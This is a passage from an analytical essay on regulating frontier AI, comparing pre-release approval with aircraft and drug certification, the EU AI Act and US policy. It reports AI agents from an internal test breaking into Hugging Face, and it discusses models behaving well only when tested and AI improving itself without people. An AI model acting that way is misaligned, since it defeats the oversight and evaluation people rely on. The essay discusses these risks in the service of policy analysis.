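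That agreement broke down as online business grew. The government treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies generally couldn't sell it abroad unless they weakened it or arranged for officials to have access to a key. But banks and shops increasingly needed strong encryption. In 1996 a report from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that wider use would do more good than harm. Court cases and new policies removed most of the controls within a few years.

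Vermeer reports mixed results. The controls very likely slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but the people who most worried officials could still get it. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Worst for a security policy, the weak "export-grade" options that engineers had built into technical standards were still causing security holes in 2023.

Kapoor and Narayanan treat this as a reason not to restrict a technology just because it looks dangerous. This holds where AI resembles encryption, as when a hospital could use a model to find the flaws in its own network. Encryption mainly protects the people who have it, so restricting it made the government's own citizens less safe. A detailed recipe for a pathogen protects almost nobody, so the precedent is a much stronger argument against restricting security tools than against restricting help with biological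 weapons.

Vermeer thinks each of the four technologies he studied offers lessons for AI, though none is a complete model. The history of encryption shows that controls are fragile once companies and researchers stop seeing them as legitimate. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), a working paper from George Washington University, uses a different set of cases: commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. It examines whether AI needs an entirely new framework or whether existing principles and agencies can deal with at least some of the concerns. The choice of cases matters a great deal, because anyone could put up a website without permission, while an airline can't carry passengers in an aircraft that no authority has certified.

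### Regulating effects, and who has to prove what

Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* makes an older argument for a similar conclusion, without forecasting slow adoption. It recommends regulating AI's effects rather than the technology itself, which it compares to stormproofing buildings rather than regulating the wind. Governments regulated railway rates and worker safety rather than tracks and switches. With the telegraph and telephone, they focused on fair access for customers.

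The distinction is useful, but some earlier laws blur it. In 1893 Congress required American railways to fit trains with air brakes and automatic couplers, because workers were dying for lack of them. The law regulated equipment for the sake of its effects. A rule that AI models must pass a safety test could have the same justification. The Brookings essay also concedes that AI gives regulators less time than earlier technologies did. The spindle, a hallmark of the first Industrial Revolution, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, which left governments plenty of time to catch up.

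The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, goes further and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to regulate before harm occurs. Its paper *Rules for Robots* sets out four steps, drawn from the American government's guidance on rule-making. Advocates of regulation must show that a problem exists and is more than a few anecdotes, define a measurable goal, compare several remedies, including doing nothing, and rank these by factors such as cost and the new risks they create. The paper also argues that caution can cause deaths. By some estimates, European rules on genetically modified crops delayed golden rice, which is engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by up to ten years.

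The think tank allows an exception for risks that are "fairly likely to occur and also devastating and irreversible". It considers legal limits reasonable on access to software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. Its disagreement with supporters of precaution is therefore narrower than it looks, since they also care most about irreversible harm, but they would act while the likelihood of that harm was still in doubt.

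The case is weak in two places. It argues that resilience should be the default because it comes out ahead in four of eight scenarios, while prevention never clearly wins, but counting scenarios gives a harmless future the same weight as a catastrophic one. The think tank also warns that even disclosure rules can be burdensome, although companies hold most of the evidence needed to prove that a model is dangerous. Without those rules, advocates of regulation may be unable to meet the burden of proof, however real the danger is.

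### What the evidence so far shows

The forecast of slow change is now old enough to compare with some data. AI's abilities have certainly grown quickly. The research group METR tracks them by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the time horizon of the best models at about an hour and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. Amodei says progress has sped up since.

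METR's figures are evidence about invention. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which the two wrote in 2025 would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and a company that wants to replace an employee will usually want success more than half the time.

For the later stages, the best evidence comes from programming, where AI has spread furthest. Commenting on Anthropic's figures for the automation of its own research, Narayanan recalled that a year earlier many people expected software output to rise dramatically once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since more or less reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are any better off. The gain shrinks at each step from writing code to shipping a product to helping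 a customer, much as the theory predicts. However, this is Narayanan's own reading of the industry, and he has an interest in defending the theory.

Adoption is easy to exaggerate. More than a billion people use AI, but many of them don't use it much. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. That estimate is now over two years old, and the share is probably higher today. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson found no upheaval in the American economy, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

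All of this fits slow adoption, but also a slow start followed by a sudden rise. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may come gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the rival view that superintelligence, unlike electricity, would transform the world very soon after it arrived. Electrification was slow because people had to work out how to redesign factories. If an AI system could do the redesigning, the delay might be much shorter.

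Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, where AI models can't access it. They add that other knowledge comes only from trying things on people, as in drug trials or economic policy, and that societies won't let such experiments multiply as quickly as software can. This seems right for medicines but is less convincing for work done entirely on computers, including much of AI research.

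They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance already limits what anyone can foresee. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between people and AI systems, so its results will publicly disprove the prediction if the AI systems do much better than the best human teams.

### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

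Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. A criminal with a capable model doesn't have to retrain a workforce or rebuild a factory. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. Thompson was reassured about jobs but not about criminal misuse. He thought the cyber and biological risks, and abilities that surprise even the developers, could justify stopping companies from releasing some products.

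Kapoor and Narayanan concede the premise but reply that the danger from misuse never depended on the speed of adoption. They say it depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, which governments can influence by strengthening the defenders. They also argue that restrictions would not delay the spread of dangerous abilities for long, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A longer delay would require controlling which models anyone may publish, and they ask supporters of restriction to say where that control would end.

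They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause those harms, or bypasses the normal legislative process. Voluntary testing before release is low on this scale, and they think it could give defenders useful time to prepare.

The value of a few months' delay depends on how defenders use it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in important software so that its maintainers can fix them. But finding a flaw doesn't help until the maintainers fix it and users install the fix. If those steps are slow, the case for investing in resilience is stronger, but so is the case for delay. The two authors think Glasswing is not enough on its own, and want help for schools, hospitals and power grids that can't defend themselves.

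Resilience also requires a government that can pass laws, fund repairs and coordinate many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this, and that restrictions are tempting partly because a president can impose them alone. In May 2026 they were still waiting for concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and legal protection for safety researchers.

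Dangers that arise inside a laboratory are harder to explain with this theory. The 2025 essay assumes that a system must prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a badly behaved one would fail early. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had not been through any such process, since they were part of an internal test and no customer had adopted them. Defences of the kind the essay recommends can still limit the damage from such an escape, but Hugging Face's own defences did not keep the agents out.

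In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In his comment on Anthropic's figures, he argued that even if AI fully automated individual tasks, people would still have essential work to do between those tasks, and so a chance to keep control. A closed loop in which AI improves itself without people could remove that chance. He considers such a loop a more important and practical target for regulation than any threshold of computing power. A rule against it would apply to development inside a company, before there was a product for any sector regulator to examine.

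## Approval before release, as for aircraft and medicines

Kapoor and Narayanan accept voluntary testing before release because it could give defenders time to prepare. Amodei wants to make the tests compulsory and let the government act on the results. In 2023 and 2024 he thought nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules, so Anthropic later supported disclosure laws such as SB 53, which would at least produce evidence. By June 2026 he thought there was enough evidence. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities convinced him that AI could now disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security.

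### What Anthropic proposes

The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published with his essay, gives the details. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, but the financial test would exclude small companies.

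Developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. They would publish the results with each major release, and every six months they would report on the risk remaining after safeguards. Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator and give the evaluator access to its best models and the unredacted report. The evaluator would publish its own opinion of the risk, and the developer generally couldn't block its criticism.

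A model that passes every test is still dangerous if someone steals it. Developers would therefore have to protect their models' weights from outsiders and their own staff, regularly attack their own defences to find weaknesses, and tell the government what kinds they found.

A government agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, if the evaluator was biased or unqualified, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

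Amodei fears that officials might use such powers to help their friends or act on a whim, so Anthropic offers legislators several limits to choose from. The agency might need a court's approval for each remedy, except temporary emergency orders. The law might forbid the agency to act on its own opinion of a risk. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could get a quick court review.

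With these limits, the plan is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. No outsider has to clear each model, so a release can go ahead unless the agency finds a violation. If the agency can't use its own judgement, it also can't act when the developer and the evaluator overlook the same danger.

The plan still goes further than OpenAI's, which came out eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. A draft bill in Congress that month would require a form of outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

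Anthropic's definition of a reportable incident has the same gap as California's, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face could again go unreported. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if it injured no one.

### Public testers or licensed private ones

Amodei leaves open who should do the testing. A government agency could do it, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations that test models to its standards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed the second arrangement, known as a regulatory market, for AI in 2019.

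A government tester doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it can use secret intelligence about hostile states' aims. But it has to recruit from a small group of experts whom AI companies pay very well, and its leaders may answer to a president who favours certain companies. Private testers can pay more and compete to invent better tests, which is valuable while testing methods are still poor.

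But evaluators may also compete to please developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Anthropic calls the danger "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign good ones to developers at random, with a common industry fund to pay them. Evaluators would then compete for the government's approval instead of the developer's. This seems a good solution, but it needs several competent evaluators, and Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet.

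### Certifying an aircraft

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. As the FAA's *How it Works* (2026) explains, a manufacturer starts by presenting its design and applying for two certificates, one for the design and one for the factory. The FAA then fixes the rules that the aircraft must meet, and writes special conditions for any feature that the ordinary rules don't cover. For each rule, the manufacturer proposes a test, calculation, inspection or simulation, and agrees with the FAA in advance on what counts as a pass. The FAA audits the factory, inspects prototypes and oversees flight tests. It approves the design only after the manufacturer has met every requirement, and approves mass production after that.

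The rules include a numerical limit. According to *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production*, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems must be no more likely than one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause one. Nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the parts. Suppose an aircraft has two separate control systems, either of which is enough to land safely, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The chance of losing both in the same hour is

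1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

which is within the limit. This is valid only if the failures are independent. If one loose wire can disable both systems, the aircraft is only as safe as the wire.

According to the FAA's history of the agency, aviation leaders urged Congress to pass the first American rules, the Air Commerce Act of 1926, because they thought flying would never reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Crashes led to the later laws. Congress set up a new authority in 1938, after a crash in 1931 killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, and another in 1935 killed a senator. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress created the agency that became the FAA.

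Flying has since become much safer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives ten-year averages for successive generations of jets. The earliest had 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights around 1981, while the newest had 0.04 in 2025. MIT News' *Study*, which reports work by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, puts passengers' worldwide risk of dying each time they boarded a plane at 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) and the Airbus report both slightly understate the risk for 2025. They leave out that year's Air India crash, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not established its cause.

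It is hard to say how much regulation contributed to the improvement in air safety. Airbus credits regulators, but also better training, a strong safety culture and new technology, such as systems that warn pilots when they are getting too close to the ground. Certification alone can't explain the improvement, because it was already decades old in the late 1990s, when the FAA aimed to cut the death rate on American airlines by 80%. By 2007–2015 the risk per flight had fallen by 95% (NEXTOR, 2019). Barnett also found that passengers in the least safe group of countries faced 36.5 times the risk of those in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same models, so most of the gap must come from how countries maintain aircraft, train pilots and manage air traffic.

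The record is therefore good evidence for a whole system of oversight, of which certification is one part. That system also took a long time and many deaths to build. Boeing counts more than 30,000 people killed aboard commercial jets since 1959. The aviation industry could learn from its disasters because each was limited to the people on a few aircraft and those beneath them, and a catastrophe caused by AI might not be limited in this way.

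### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even this system can fail badly. The FAA's certification service has about 1,300 staff, too few to check every detail of every aircraft, so the law lets the agency delegate some of the work to qualified people at the manufacturers. The practice dates from the 1920s. The FAA insists that it has never allowed companies to certify themselves.

Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012, and the FAA granted it in 2017 as an amendment to the certificate of an older 737. Two of the aircraft crashed within two years of the model entering service, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe should have prevented this, but Boeing had not classified an MCAS failure as catastrophic. Its engineers had assumed that pilots would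 recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about how MCAS worked.

More government testing might not have been enough. The FAA says its own experts tested the flight controls, including MCAS, in the air. The manufacturer had given them a false picture of the danger. Congress tightened the law in 2020, and since 2022 companies have had to report attempts to interfere with employees who do the FAA's work. In 2024 an expert panel made 53 further recommendations to Boeing and the FAA.

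Anthropic's plan avoids one weakness of this arrangement by barring evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. But the developer would still write the main risk report, which the evaluator would review. If the developer wrongly assumed that a danger was minor, the evaluator would have to notice the mistake, as the FAA should have done with MCAS. Giving evaluators the model as well as the report makes them more likely to notice.

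### Approving a drug

American drug approval also grew out of disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for FAA-style approval of AI, describes a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

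That law was weak by modern standards. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it missed the deadline, the drug could go on sale. When Frances Kelsey joined the agency in 1960, it had only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drugs, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). One of Kelsey's first cases was thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She thought at first only that the manufacturer had not proved it safe, not that it was unsafe, and she kept asking for better evidence. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, more than 10,000 of them worldwide but only 17 in the United States.

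The scandal led to the drug amendments of 1962, which Congress passed unanimously. Companies now had to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug worked. The FDA got 180 days to decide, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency did not respond. A stubborn reviewer had already kept thalidomide off the market by applying the older safety law. The main new requirement, proof that a drug worked, would not have kept it off, because thalidomide was an effective sedative.

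Today a company tests a promising drug in the laboratory and in animals, then on a few people to find a tolerable dose. It then tests the drug on patients with the disease, and finally runs a large trial that usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA weighs the benefits against the side effects and continues to monitor the drug after it goes on sale. Amodei says drugs usually spend seven to eight years in the regulatory system. He asks drug regulators to be less sceptical and to move faster in the same essay in which he proposes an approval regime for AI.

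### The cost of waiting

Sick people lose when a regulator delays or discourages a good drug. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that the 1962 amendments had greatly reduced innovation. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active chemicals a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He calculated that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they saved by no longer buying useless ones, and that overall the law did as much harm as a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

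A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes policymakers' reaction to several studies of this kind as "exceedingly chilly". Critics had some reason for doubt, because researchers offered other explanations for the decline, and introductions of new combinations of old drugs had started to fall before the law passed. But introductions of drugs with new chemicals were steady until 1962 and then dropped by more than half, so the law probably caused much of the decline.

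The value of the missing drugs is harder to estimate. Patients lose little if a company abandons a slightly different version of an existing pill, but a great deal if it abandons a cure. Peltzman estimated the value from consumers' behaviour and experts' ratings, both of which are imperfect guides to drugs that were never sold.

More recent evidence also shows that delay is harmful. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that easier approval of generic drugs after 2017 lowered prices, and that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits.

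Peltzman's result is a weaker argument against testing AI than it first appears, because he was judging a rule that drugs must work, which Congress had added to an existing rule that they must be safe. Nobody proposes that AI companies prove their models useful. But a safety test can also delay a useful model or discourage a company from building one, and the people who would have benefited may never find out. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because their agency faces a public scandal if it approves a dangerous model but usually not if it delays a good one.

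### Does AI fit?

| | New airliner | New drug | Frontier model under Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The design meets every applicable rule | Benefits outweigh the risks | It has assessed and reduced four kinds of risk |
| Who runs most of the tests | Manufacturer | Drug company | Developer, with an outside evaluator |
| Usual time | 5 to 9 years | 7 to 8 years | Not fixed |
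| If the regulator does nothing | No passengers | No sale | Release goes ahead |
| Numerical limit for catastrophe | One in a billion per flight hour | None | None |

AI has no agreed standard of acceptable failure. California's definition of a catastrophe specifies the number of deaths but not how unlikely they must be, and Anthropic refers only to a "significant risk". *Certified Safe* ranks writing a complete list of requirements among the hardest problems for any approval scheme. Supporters can reply that drug regulators manage without a universal number, and that an approval scheme for AI could start with a few dangers, as Anthropic does, and add others later. That is reasonable, but a court will struggle to review a decision about "significant" risk if nobody has defined the word.

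It is also hard to predict from tests how a model will behave in use. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every million conversations. The chance that *n* randomly chosen test conversations are all harmless is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^*n*,

which falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about 3 million. An evaluator who ran 10,000 tests would almost certainly miss the problem. Real users are worse than random, because some of them search for the one request that works. Aircraft engineers avoid such enormous tests by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts, but two AI safeguards built on similar models may both fall for the same trick.

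Test results may be misleading. *Certified Safe* notes that Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not in normal driving. Regulators could eventually find a device in a car, but a developer could hide a similar trick more easily in an AI model because scientists understand so little of how these models work internally. A model might also learn to behave well during tests without anyone intending it.

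One response is to test a model with its safeguards removed. If it still can't help design a pathogen, the reliability of the safeguards hardly matters. This works well for weak models but is less reassuring as models gain dangerous abilities, which Amodei thinks has already happened with hacking. Evaluators then have to judge the safeguards, and no one has a reliable way to show that they will hold against every attacker.

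AI models also change much more often than aircraft. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a one-time certificate is inadequate for a system that changes between tests. *Certified Safe* would have developers repeat a sample of the tests after a change, but they could usually fix safety problems without taking the model out of service. That seems workable if someone can tell which changes matter, which may be difficult. The FAA spent five years on the 737 MAX, which was also a change to an approved product.

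No AI company will accept a five-year wait before release. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested that companies submit models for review up to 30 days before release, half the time the FDA's Frances Kelsey had for a first decision on thalidomide. Testing a model takes less time than a drug trial because evaluators can run many tests at once by computer, but a month leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

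### Models that never leave the company

*US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* explains that around 20,000 Americans had taken thalidomide by 1962, although the FDA had not approved it. The manufacturer had distributed it in an unregulated trial. Requiring approval before sale didn't protect the people who took it, and requiring approval before release would leave the same gap for AI. A developer may use its best model for months to write code and run experiments before offering it to customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test, so a check before release would have come too late.

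Anthropic's plan would partly fix this. Its risk reports would cover models used only inside the company if they are substantially riskier than those it sells. But the reports could be six months apart, long enough for a company to use a dangerous model to build the next one. Anthropic says reports may have to become more frequent if progress speeds up.

*Certified Safe* proposes an earlier check, in which a developer would need permission before it started training a very large model. The regulator would monitor the training and agree on the tests while the training was under way. The paper argues that the government could detect secret training fairly easily, because it needs so much computing power, but that unauthorised use inside a company is one of the hardest problems. Finding a data centre is much easier for inspectors than seeing what its owner is doing with a finished model. For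 this reason, some later proposals for a slowdown would place outside evaluators inside the companies.

A more modest idea is to require an evaluation before a company uses a model to develop its successor. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers this more practical than a ban on recursive self-improvement, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had met them. The 1962 drug amendments suggest such a rule is at least possible, because they regulated trials as well as sales, for example by requiring companies to get patients' consent.

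### A new regulator or stronger old ones

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of ability and could take the licence away. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

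The Trump administration has sent mixed signals about regulating AI. In early July an outgoing adviser ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Two weeks later, after complaints about the government's recent curbs on new models, PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering a safety regulator.

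It was modeled on FINRA, an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Hassabis had just proposed something similar for AI, with voluntary tests that would later become a condition of release in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations article considers this workable but warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. The article proposes that people with no industry funding write the safety standards, while AI companies pay for shared testing tools.

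The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would prefer a public commission. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he proposes one with five members and the power to investigate companies, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. He hasn't decided whether it should grant licences. He would like it to be independent of the president, but doubts this is possible after recent Supreme Court decisions. A president could promise not to dismiss members without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

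Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that the danger of White House control is a reason to rely on independent standards and audits instead. The danger is serious, because a president could block a release to punish a company that had annoyed him. But giving the job to an existing agency wouldn't remove the danger, because the president controls most of those too. Limits on what any regulator may consider, like those Anthropic suggests, would help more than the choice of agency. Private auditors also need legal backing, or a company can ignore a bad report.

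Lorica usually prefers to apply existing laws sector by sector. The FDA knows more about medical software than a new AI agency would, and companies would not have to satisfy two regulators with different rules. But general-purpose models still have no regulator of their own, so it seems sensible to leave particular uses to the existing agencies and make one body responsible for catastrophic risks from the models themselves.

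Whoever gets that job will need expert staff and a right to see the models. Today's evaluators often have neither, since companies grant access one release at a time and employ most of the experts. Aviation also offers a reason to separate accident investigation from approval. In the United States, the FAA certifies aircraft and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, so the officials who approved an aircraft's design don't make the final judgment on why it crashed.

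## What the European Union and the United States have done

The European Union gave much of the work of regulating AI to the kind of authorities that already inspect toys, lifts and machinery. Its AI Act, which became law in August 2024, extends the EU's product safety method to software. The United States has no comparable law, but in June 2026, without a new statute, its government forced one company to withdraw its best models and got another to hold back a release.

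### Product safety law for software

Since the 1980s, European legislators have regulated many products by setting broad requirements and leaving the details to private standards bodies. Many members of these bodies' committees are industry experts. For example, the law requires that a toy must not choke a small child, and the standard specifies a small cylinder. Any loose part that fits inside the cylinder is too small for a toddler's toy. A manufacturer that follows the standard can presume that it has obeyed the law. The manufacturer checks its own product, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark that appears on European toys and kettles.

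Lawyers call this check a conformity assessment. For more dangerous products, including many medical devices, the manufacturer must hire an officially approved testing organisation, or "notified body". Once a product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect it, demand the manufacturer's records and order a recall. This method is much lighter than the approval of aircraft or drugs, because many products reach the shops before any official has looked at them.

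The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for.

| Class | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Building face-recognition databases by scraping photos from the internet | Nobody may sell or use the system for this |
| High risk because of its use | Hiring, credit scoring, marking exams, border control | Testing, records, human oversight, conformity assessment |
| High risk because it is part of a regulated product | AI safety components in medical devices or lifts | Similar duties, as part of the product's existing safety assessment |
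| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people they are dealing with AI, or label the content |
| Everything else | Spam filters | No special duties |

### A hiring tool, step by step

The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, which includes software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Some tools that do only narrow clerical tasks can be exempt from the high-risk category, but not if they profile people.

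Before selling the tool, the company must work out how it could do harm and reduce the risk. The company must examine the training data for bias, because a tool trained on data from an employer that preferred men may have learned to prefer them too. It must also measure the tool's accuracy, protect it against tampering, make it keep logs, and design it so that a recruiter can understand and overrule a ranking. The company must record all this in a technical file and keep the file for ten years.

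The company then does the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body. It signs the declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

The employer has duties too. It must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell its staff and the candidates that it is using AI. A rejected candidate can ask the employer to explain what part the tool played.

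After the sale, the company must monitor the tool and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination against women can be reportable even if nobody is physically hurt. California's rule on loss of control requires physical harm. If authorities find that the tool breaks the rules, they can make the company fix or withdraw it. They can also fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

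### Missing standards

For a hiring tool, there is no equivalent of the cylinder. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for some jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A perfect tool would pick exactly those 80 people. It would make no mistakes, yet it would select 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The women's rate would be

30% / 50% = 60%

of the men's, and American agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats anything below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. To even out the rates, the tool would have to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women. No tool can both avoid all mistakes and select the two groups at the same rate, unless the groups are equally qualified. Whoever writes the standard has to decide which matters more.

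That is a political decision. In 2021, when the Act was still a draft, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that it would leave such decisions to private standards bodies. The standards are also late. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for them in 2023, and companies were still waiting for many of them when the duties were about to begin.

The duties for hiring tools and the other listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines. A hiring tool that private employers are already using by the new date is generally exempt until someone significantly changes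 its design.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause because they found the rules unclear and overlapping. The rules burden small firms most, since a technical file costs about as much to write for ten customers as for ten thousand. More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the Omnibus as an attack on fundamental rights. Older laws on discrimination and personal data still protect job applicants, but they will wait 16 months longer for a rule that makes developers check for bias before selling a tool.

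The businesses had a good case, because without standards a company can't be sure what it has to do. But a delay of this kind creates a bad incentive, because companies whose experts sit on the standards committees gain time whenever those committees are slow.

### Models without a single purpose

The Commission's original 2021 draft classified AI by its intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, since the same model can rank job candidates, write software and answer medical questions. Under the draft, a small firm that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have been responsible for training data it had never seen and could not change.

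ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while EU legislators were still debating the draft AI Act, and they eventually added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and preferred self-regulation through codes of conduct. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, give firms that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

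The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in Anthropic's plan. Its developer must also test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

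The EU's rules for general-purpose models take very little from product safety law. The models need no conformity assessment or CE mark, and the Commission enforces the rules itself instead of leaving that to national inspectors. Since August 2026 it has been able to test models, fine developers and, if necessary, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't approve models before release.

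The chapter does follow product law in applying to models on the European market. This works well for regulating foreign developers, because an American or Chinese company that sells in Europe has the same duties as a European one. But it is poorly suited to models that stay inside a laboratory, so the Act might not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### A voluntary review in Washington

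After Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House drafted an executive order (an instruction from the president to federal agencies). The White House cut the planned government review of new models from 90 days to 30 and postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump signed the order privately on 2 June.

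The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells the National Security Agency to run classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they and officials select together. A model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered. Because the tests are secret, a developer may have to ask officials whether its model is covered.

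The same section of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This fits the White House's account of its policy in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which credits Trump with eliminating his predecessor's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but should have made it compulsory. Another article on the legal site Just Security argued that compulsory permits would need an existing law or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt without either. The administration found an existing law to rely on ten days after Trump signed the order.

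### Nineteen days without Fable 5

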